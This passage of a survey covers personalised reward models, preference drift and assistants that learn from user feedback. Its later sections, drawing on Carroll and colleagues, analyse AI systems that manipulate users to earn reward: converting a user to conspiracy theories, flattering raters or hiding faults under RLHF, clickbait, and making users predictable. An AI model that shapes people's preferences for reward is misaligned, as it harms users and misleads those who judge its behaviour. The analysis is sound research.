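−log σ(r(x, c, y⁺) − r(x, c, y⁻)).

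If nobody supplies the description, the system has to guess one, ĉ. Write Δ_c for the true difference in value between two answers in context c, and Δ̂_c for the model's estimate of it. The total error is then at most

|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term is the model's error when it has the correct context, and the second is how much guessing the wrong context changes its estimate. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, the model's total error is at most 0.7. A wrong guess adds no error if both contexts lead to the same estimate.

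To test how well models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is that the essay include facts about nutrition and history, and the other is that it cover the economic effect on the food industry. The two criteria favour different answers, so a model that ignores them scores 50%.

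The researchers fine-tuned a reward model with 7 billion parameters on about 34,000 examples, some of them from an ordinary preference dataset. Multifaceted Bench, in the last column, is a dataset from another group:

| Model | Short criterion | Described scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

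The results in the first two columns probably overstate the benefit, because the training and test examples came from the same process. The gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned to use context in general.

Models sometimes failed to follow even an explicit instruction. When the criterion favoured bad answers, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still chose the normally preferred answer 86.5% of the time on one dataset. The fine-tuned model chose it 29.3% of the time on that dataset, but 51.8% of the time on real chatbot conversations.

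### How many answers identify a user?

A written context can also describe a user. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. It then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of those labels, and the fine-tuned reward model used the reconstruction to predict the rest:

| Information about the user | Average accuracy | Profile 3 | Profile 5 |
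|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 31.3% | 53.0% |
| 2 comparisons | 63.7% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| 8 comparisons | 69.6% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| 32 comparisons | 76.2% | 76.4% | 60.5% |
| The true profile | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.2% |

On average, two comparisons provided 40% of the benefit of knowing the true profile, and 32 provided 85%. The model's default assumptions were wrong for Profile 3, so a few comparisons helped a lot. For Profile 5, 32 comparisons provided only about half the benefit, and the model got a third of its predictions wrong even when given the true profile.

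Real users may need more comparisons. The same language model wrote the labels and reconstructed the profiles, so it may have recognised its own way of expressing a preference.

Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user, and fewer if some answers are predictable or mistaken. VPL and profile inference can work with only a few answers because they assume that the user resembles people in the training data or fits a description that a language model would generate. A person with unusual preferences, like the parent whose weight on stove distance lay far outside the training range, would need to give many more answers.

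### Reward models tested in 2025 and 2026

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested six reward models with descriptions of a user's values and preferred style. The descriptions raised accuracy, but even in the best setting it was still over 25% below the oracle level. Language-model judges gained more from descriptions of values than of style, while classifier-type reward models did better on style.

Other work focuses on explicit criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines reward models that score answers by any principle stated in words, and introduces a benchmark for them. *RLBFF* (2025) builds a smaller benchmark of 487 examples from human judgements on single points, such as whether an answer repeats itself. Its human judgements are an advantage over Pitis and colleagues' test, where a language model wrote the correct answers.

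*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used questions from 2,830 people, each with a list of points the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters scored how well the answers covered the points, and the averages were about 4.9 out of 5 for answers that followed the list and 1.5 for those that avoided it.

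| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, with the same fine-tuning data | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

The reward models in this comparison received no information about the user, so the best score, 75.94%, measures how often a person's wishes match what a general judge would favour. It does not measure how well a judge follows a known context, although Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. The models may also have scored higher by favouring answers of better general quality, since raters gave the rejected answers lower scores for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers).

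In a separate test, adding ten of the user's earlier questions and comments to the input lowered the reward models' accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained another model to turn this history into a list of likely criteria. With the list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. Current reward models thus seem to use stated criteria better than raw evidence about the user.

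VPL's scores are weak evidence about learning from a few answers, because the dataset has only one question per user and the method had to be adapted. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which writes a description of the user from past interactions, was also adapted and scored between 58% and 62%.

Higher accuracy on the benchmark doesn't guarantee better chatbot answers either. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select a small chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot, then compared the reward models' ranking by answer quality with their ranking on the benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than the correlations for earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this low could easily arise by chance.

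### When disagreement is noise

All these methods assume that at least some disagreement reflects what people want. Pitis and colleagues cite studies in which two labellers agree only about 65% of the time. This rate would result if everyone wanted the same thing but made a mistake 23% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but people divided 77% to 23% on every question. A dataset with one label per person is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

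If disagreement comes from noise of the same kind on every answer, the Borda ranking is still correct and more labels are enough. If labellers are really divided, more labels only make the wrong compromise more precise. But if noise is treated as a division, cautious DPL would avoid an answer that labellers merely found hard to judge, just as it avoids one that half of them dislike.

Developers could ask the same people the same questions again after a delay. In the example, people who make random mistakes would repeat their answers 65% of the time, while people with stable preferences would always repeat them. Collecting several labels from each person also helps, because real preferences produce patterns across questions that independent mistakes don't.

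VPL relies on such patterns. Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the answers that VPL used to identify a user. With a quarter reversed, VPL still outperformed the earlier methods, and longer lists of answers helped. For example, if two equally common kinds of user disagree on every question and each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, two answers identify the user's kind 75% of the time. Eight answers do so 93% of the time. With half reversed, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than the ordinary model. VPL also matched the ordinary model when all users had the same preferences, so its extra flexibility did little harm in these tests.

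Consistent answers can still be misleading. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are

η + β(vᵢ − vⱼ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the values the person would give the answers after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a default tendency to choose one of the two. If someone chooses the longer of two answers 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. The longer answer may be worth 1 more to a person who pays full attention (β = 1), or 2 more to one who pays half as much. It may also be worth no more at all to someone who tends to choose long answers by default.

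The paper proves that for any proposed values, some set of defaults fits the comparisons perfectly. More comparisons or a larger network can't resolve this ambiguity. Repeating the question doesn't help either, because a person with a habit of choosing the longer answer will probably do so again. A developer could instead show the same person versions of the answers that are equal in length and give them more time. If the preference disappears, a reward model that learned it as part of the user's character would have personalised the chatbot to a habit.

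## Assistants whose users change their minds

A user who asked a chatbot for long answers in spring may want short ones by autumn. If the developer pools the labels from both periods, the change looks like a disagreement between two users. Working out afterwards when the preference changed doesn't help much either, because the assistant has to adapt soon after the change. It can ask the user, wait for a correction or give old evidence less weight. The problem is harder when the assistant itself caused the change.

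### An assistant that keeps notes

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an assistant that starts with no information about a user and writes notes as it works. Their method, PAHF, doesn't fit a reward function. A language model (GPT-4o) reads short notes such as "favourite drink is Coke" and works out from them what the user would want. For each request, the assistant does the following:

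1. It searches the user's notes for the most relevant ones.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, it asks one question and writes down the answer.
3. It acts.
4. If the user objects, the language model decides whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping. If it does, the assistant rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if no note is similar enough.

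In one example, the assistant asks Kate what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, the assistant brings Coke, and she replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she wants coffee. Kate's first correction adds a context the assistant was missing, and in her second she tells it that she has changed her mind. If she had said only "No, tea" on the second day, the assistant might have concluded that she no longer liked Coke at all. A single sentence from her can distinguish the two explanations, while inferring the difference from her choices alone could take many observations.

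The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users in two settings. In the household setting, a robot fetches and puts away objects for 40 users with deliberately unusual tastes that depend on context. In the shopping setting, the assistant serves 20 users and picks one of three products or none, and a product is acceptable only if all its features are. In both settings, the assistant first learned with feedback and then took a test without any. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both stages. They reversed the household rules, so a user who wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and reshuffled the shopping preferences at random.

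| Assistant | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. Its notes gave a clear but outdated answer to each request, so it did not ask. In the shop, the same assistant improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Reshuffling leaves some old preferences in place, and the assistant had received more feedback by then, but neither fact clearly explains so large a gain.

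PAHF has the highest score in every column, but after the household change it leads the assistant that learns from corrections alone by only 0.5 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.3. (The paper's text gives 70.5% and 67.9% as the results after the change, but its table lists them as the results before it.) Questions helped mainly at the start, when they prevented mistakes that the corrections-only assistant had to make to learn.

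PAHF also recovered less fully in the household than the fall from 70.5% to 68.8% suggests. The new preferences were evidently easier to guess, since the assistant without memory gained 12.5 points, and PAHF's lead over it shrank from 38.2 points to 24.0.

Each household user made 30 requests per learning stage, and the assistant went through them several times. That is a modest amount of data for one person, but the simulated users were unusually helpful. For example, when users in the shop corrected the assistant, they named the feature that made the product unacceptable.

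### Why questions beforehand can miss a change

Liang and colleagues also prove that corrections can be essential. Their proof uses two actions, 0 and 1, and T tasks that all look the same. Action 0 is right until some task τ, and action 1 is right from then on. Every τ from 1 to T is equally likely.

An assistant that gets no feedback after acting has no evidence about τ, so its choices can't depend on when the switch happens. At task t, action 1 is wrong if the switch comes later, which has probability (T − t)/T, and action 0 is wrong if it has already happened, which has probability t/T. The assistant's chance of a mistake is therefore at least the smaller of these two probabilities. Adding up the smaller probability for each task gives an expected total of at least about T/4 mistakes. With 100 tasks, the best plan is to choose action 0 for the first half and action 1 for the second, which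 gives 25 mistakes on average.

If there is one switch, an assistant that is told about its mistakes makes at most one, because its first error reveals the switch. With K switches, it makes at most K mistakes, however many tasks there are.

The proof assumes that the tasks are clear and that the assistant asks only about unclear ones. "Clear" must mean clear to an assistant that ignores the possibility of a switch. An assistant that considered this possibility would have a 50% chance of being wrong at the middle task, which makes the task ambiguous by the paper's definition. It could then ask about the task even if its notes seemed to give the answer. If it checked before every tenth task, it would ask 10 questions and make 4.5 mistakes on average. So an assistant needs corrections only if it never double-checks what it believes.

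The bound of K mistakes also requires every correction to be truthful and to reveal the right action for all later tasks until the next switch. The household users had rules in nine categories, from drinks to storage. When all the rules reverse at once, a correction about tea doesn't reveal where the person now wants the plates, so the assistant can make many mistakes after a single switch.

For unclear tasks, Liang and colleagues add a second bound. If each question has m equally informative answers, k questions reduce the chance of a mistake to at most 1 in mᵏ. With 200 unclear tasks and four-way questions, asking one question per task leaves at most 50 expected mistakes, and asking two leaves at most about 12. This bound also assumes truthful answers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no specific way to handle mistaken ones. An assistant that rewrites a note after every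 correction will do so even when the user misspoke and hasn't changed their mind.

### Letting old labels fade

Averaging over many labels reduces the effect of labeling mistakes, but it also makes a learner slower to adapt when the person's preferences change. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) compromised by giving each label less weight as it ages. They adapted this approach from earlier work on bandits, which are problems where a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes only that option's reward. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply it to fine-tuning language models.

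Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a chatbot on comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO treats the chatbot's own probabilities as a reward:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the chatbot during tuning, π_ref is the chatbot before tuning, and τ sets the scale. An answer has a high reward if tuning has made it more likely. (The full formula has another term, which is the same for every answer to a request and cancels in comparisons.) The non-stationary version, NS-DPO, multiplies the usual loss by a weight that depends on the label's age:

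−γ^age · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

With γ = 0.95 and one label per time step, the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and so on. They add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a long history counts as much as 20 new labels.

The choice of γ is a trade-off. Take a person who chooses the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, then changes and chooses the longer one 70% of the time. A learner estimates the share of short choices with a weighted average of a long record:

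| γ | Total weight | New labels needed to outweigh the old | Typical error when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 15 points |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 7 points |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 3 points |

Without discounting, a learner with 1,000 old labels would need more than 1,000 new ones to detect that a user's preference has changed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.80, it needs only about four, but an error of 15 points in its estimate could easily make a person with a mild preference look indifferent.

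Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one experiment they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and switched the reward model that labelled them partway through. Each step had about 100 labels, so with γ = 0.95 the total weight was about 2,000 labels. When the switch came at step 81, only 20% of the labels came from the new reward model, but they had 65% of the weight. This explains why ordinary DPO learned the old preferences while NS-DPO predicted more than half of the new ones correctly. In the hardest cases the gap between NS-DPO and the methods without discounting was as much as 20%. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO matched DPO.

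Another version of DPO received the time step in the request, but this barely helped, probably because the model was tested at step 101, which never appears in training.

All these changes were artificial, and in one set of tests the researchers set γ using the change point, which a developer wouldn't know. The theory likewise requires an upper limit on how much preferences drift in total. Even with that limit, its bound on the loss is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods for fixed preferences need only four times as many.

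A learner can also discount old data without storing it, by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new evidence after each label. A fraction of 0.05 gives the same weights as γ = 0.95. If the fraction instead shrinks as 1/n, the estimate is the ordinary average and eventually stops responding to change.

*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) uses a constant step size in IRL. Like Sivakumar and colleagues' method, its algorithm learns from programs that are still learning. The algorithm receives noisy estimates of the gradient, the direction in which the programs' reward R rises fastest. It moves in that direction with added random noise, giving more weight to gradients measured near its current position. Over time it visits each position α with a probability proportional to exp(βR(α)),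 where β is a constant, so the logarithm of the visit frequency gives the shape of R.

Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump at random times, more slowly than the observer learns, equally fast, or faster. The simple average above shows why speed matters. If a person's preference flips after every label, a learner with γ = 0.95 estimates the share of short choices at about 50%, as if the person had no preference. Their analysis is asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of observations needed to follow a change. Their observer also needs gradients, which a person giving demonstrations doesn't supply.

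### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting weakens all old evidence, including evidence that still holds. For example, a user who starts wanting shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to forget only the preferences that have changed.

Their program chooses between answers from different language models and then observes the user's rating of the answer it chose. A small neural network predicts the rating μ of each answer, and a matrix records how uncertain the prediction is, σ, given the answer's features. The program picks the answer with the highest value of

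μ + c · ε · σ,

where c is a constant and ε is a running average of its recent errors for this user. When it predicts well, ε is close to zero and it picks the answer with the best prediction. When it predicts badly, it tries answers it is less sure about.

After each rating, ε becomes 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the latest error. If ε is 0.1 and the program predicts 0.9 for an answer that the user rates 0.2, ε jumps to 0.52. ε therefore reacts to a change in the user's preferences after a single rating. It also reacts to a single careless rating, but two more predictions with errors of 0.1 bring it back to about 0.14.

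The matrix makes the forgetting selective. Ordinarily, each rating makes the program more certain about answers with similar features, and it never becomes less certain again. In PEARL, an unusually large error makes the program less certain about answers that share the chosen answer's features. If a user's taste in length has changed and the chosen answer was long but otherwise neutral, the program becomes less certain about length and stays as certain about formality. If the answer was both long and formal, the program becomes less certain about both, because one bad rating isn't enough to determine which feature caused the error. Selective forgetting therefore depends on answers in which the features vary separately.

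Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM (unrelated to the model of mice with the same name), a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models. The researchers added the drift in preferences themselves. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always picking the answer with the best prediction, and 2.5 points higher than the best competing bandit method. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. A model that stopped learning after the change scored 0.480, worse than picking at random (0.537).

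Each person had only about 33 interactions, so PEARL relied heavily on what the network had learned from everyone else. The theoretical guarantee is weak over so few interactions. For a user whose preferences changed, the bound on total loss is about 215, ignoring an unspecified constant, while the largest possible loss is only about 33 because ratings run from 0 to 1.

What a user says they want can also be out of date. In Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, an agent combines a stated preference with one it infers from recent history:

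combined preference = (1 − a) · stated + a · inferred.

The number a is larger when the agent is more certain of its inference. If the user's stated weight on speed is 0.8 and the inferred weight is 0.3, the agent uses 0.35 with a = 0.9 and 0.75 with a = 0.1. However, the rewards in the recorded history don't depend on what the user currently wants, so only the user's earlier statements can show a change. The agent can use the history to smooth out noise in those statements, but not to detect a change that the user never mentioned.

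### When the assistant causes the change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant like PAHF would probably treat this as a correction and rewrite its note, even though Alice had asked it to refuse such requests.

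The assistant may even have caused her to change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process. A variable θ stands for the person's frame of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the person as well as the world, with probability

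P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Adding θ to the state doesn't determine which θ should be used to evaluate each step, so it isn't enough to restore an ordinary reward, although adding the missing variable was enough when the reward depended on history. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the problem has no obvious solution.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If it stops, he returns to his original frame of mind. The original Bob values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, and the believer values it at 100. If doing nothing is always worth 0, the scores for showing him conspiracy theories at ten steps in a row are:

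| Whose judgement counts | Score | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Show them |
| Bob at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Show them |
| Bob at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Do nothing |
| Bob now, ignoring later steps | −100 | Do nothing |

One reasonable-sounding objective is to judge each moment by the person's reward at that moment, since that is who experiences it. Under this objective, changing Bob lowers the total reward at first but raises it from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two frames of mind and an irreversible change. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, making the change always gives a higher total reward over a long enough planning horizon. For example, a change that loses 100 once and then gains 1 per step makes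 up the loss after about 100 steps. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging everything by the person's final reward function gives the assistant even more freedom to change the person's mind. It would convert Bob even if there were only one step, because only his opinion after conversion would count. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, where people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then earn a high reward by flattering the reader or hiding its own faults.

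Optimizing the initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and it will win him back if he loses interest by chance. This objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that optimizes his initial reward urges him to become one and keeps him living as one, even though he now values every step at −10.

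An assistant that considers only the present step has no incentive to run a long campaign of persuasion, but it can still benefit from influence that works immediately. For example, a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because it gets a click now and loses the user's trust only later. A recommender that looks further ahead takes that loss into account and avoids clickbait. Changing how far ahead a system looks therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

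### Judging a change without taking one side

The numbers in the Bob example don't determine the right answer, even though it seems obvious. If the action were a piano lesson, the person might hate the first one (−100) and love the later ones (100). The calculation is the same, yet many people would be glad that someone pushed them to start. An assistant that serves the initial reward would block this change too.

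Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One judges outcomes by the person's values in a particular frame of mind, so someone has to decide which frame of mind is the right one. Two others depend on how the person would have changed without the assistant. The first judges each step by the reward function the person would have had at that point without the assistant, but an assistant following it can still push the poet into poetry. The second forbids the assistant to alter the person's development at all, which in most of their examples leaves it nothing to do.

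The last objective allows influence only if the person, in every frame of mind they could reach, would rate the outcome at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the assistant chooses one for which any alternative that is better in one frame of mind is worse in another. This avoids having to decide which Bob is right, and leaves no version of him worse off than without the assistant. But both the conspiracy theories and the piano lessons fail the test, because the original person dislikes them.

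Methods for tracking preferences also favour some of these objectives over others. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO closest to two of them. It gives the most weight to the preferences in the latest labels, and because the chatbot doesn't change after tuning, its future users get a model fitted to their earlier preferences. PAHF aims to minimise mistakes as judged by the user's preferences at each moment. Its theory assumes that those preferences change independently of the assistant. An assistant that could influence them could also reduce its mistakes by making the user more predictable.

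Feedback given after the consequences are known has a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that RLHF can make language models less truthful, and other work from that year which proposed simulating hindsight to reduce the harm RLHF can do. People are harder to mislead about consequences they have already seen. But hindsight offers little protection when the assistant has changed what the person wants, because the person then judges the consequences by the changed preferences.

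The examples from Carroll and colleagues are deliberately small, and they show that each objective can fail without measuring how often it would with real people. The researchers point to clickbait and flattery by chatbots as existing behaviour that fits their account. They also assume that the assistant already knows every reward function and how its actions change the person, so the problem would be harder for an assistant that had only a handful of labels. Their model also can't directly express a preference about one's own future preferences, such as Alice's first request.

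Influence, as they define it, can be tested. An assistant influences people if their preferences develop differently with it than without it, so a developer could give the assistant to a random half of a group and later ask everyone the same questions. If 40% of the users and 25% of the others had come to prefer long answers, the assistant would probably have caused the difference. To find out whether people welcome such a change, the developer would also have to ask them beforehand, because their later answers would reflect preferences that the assistant had helped to form.
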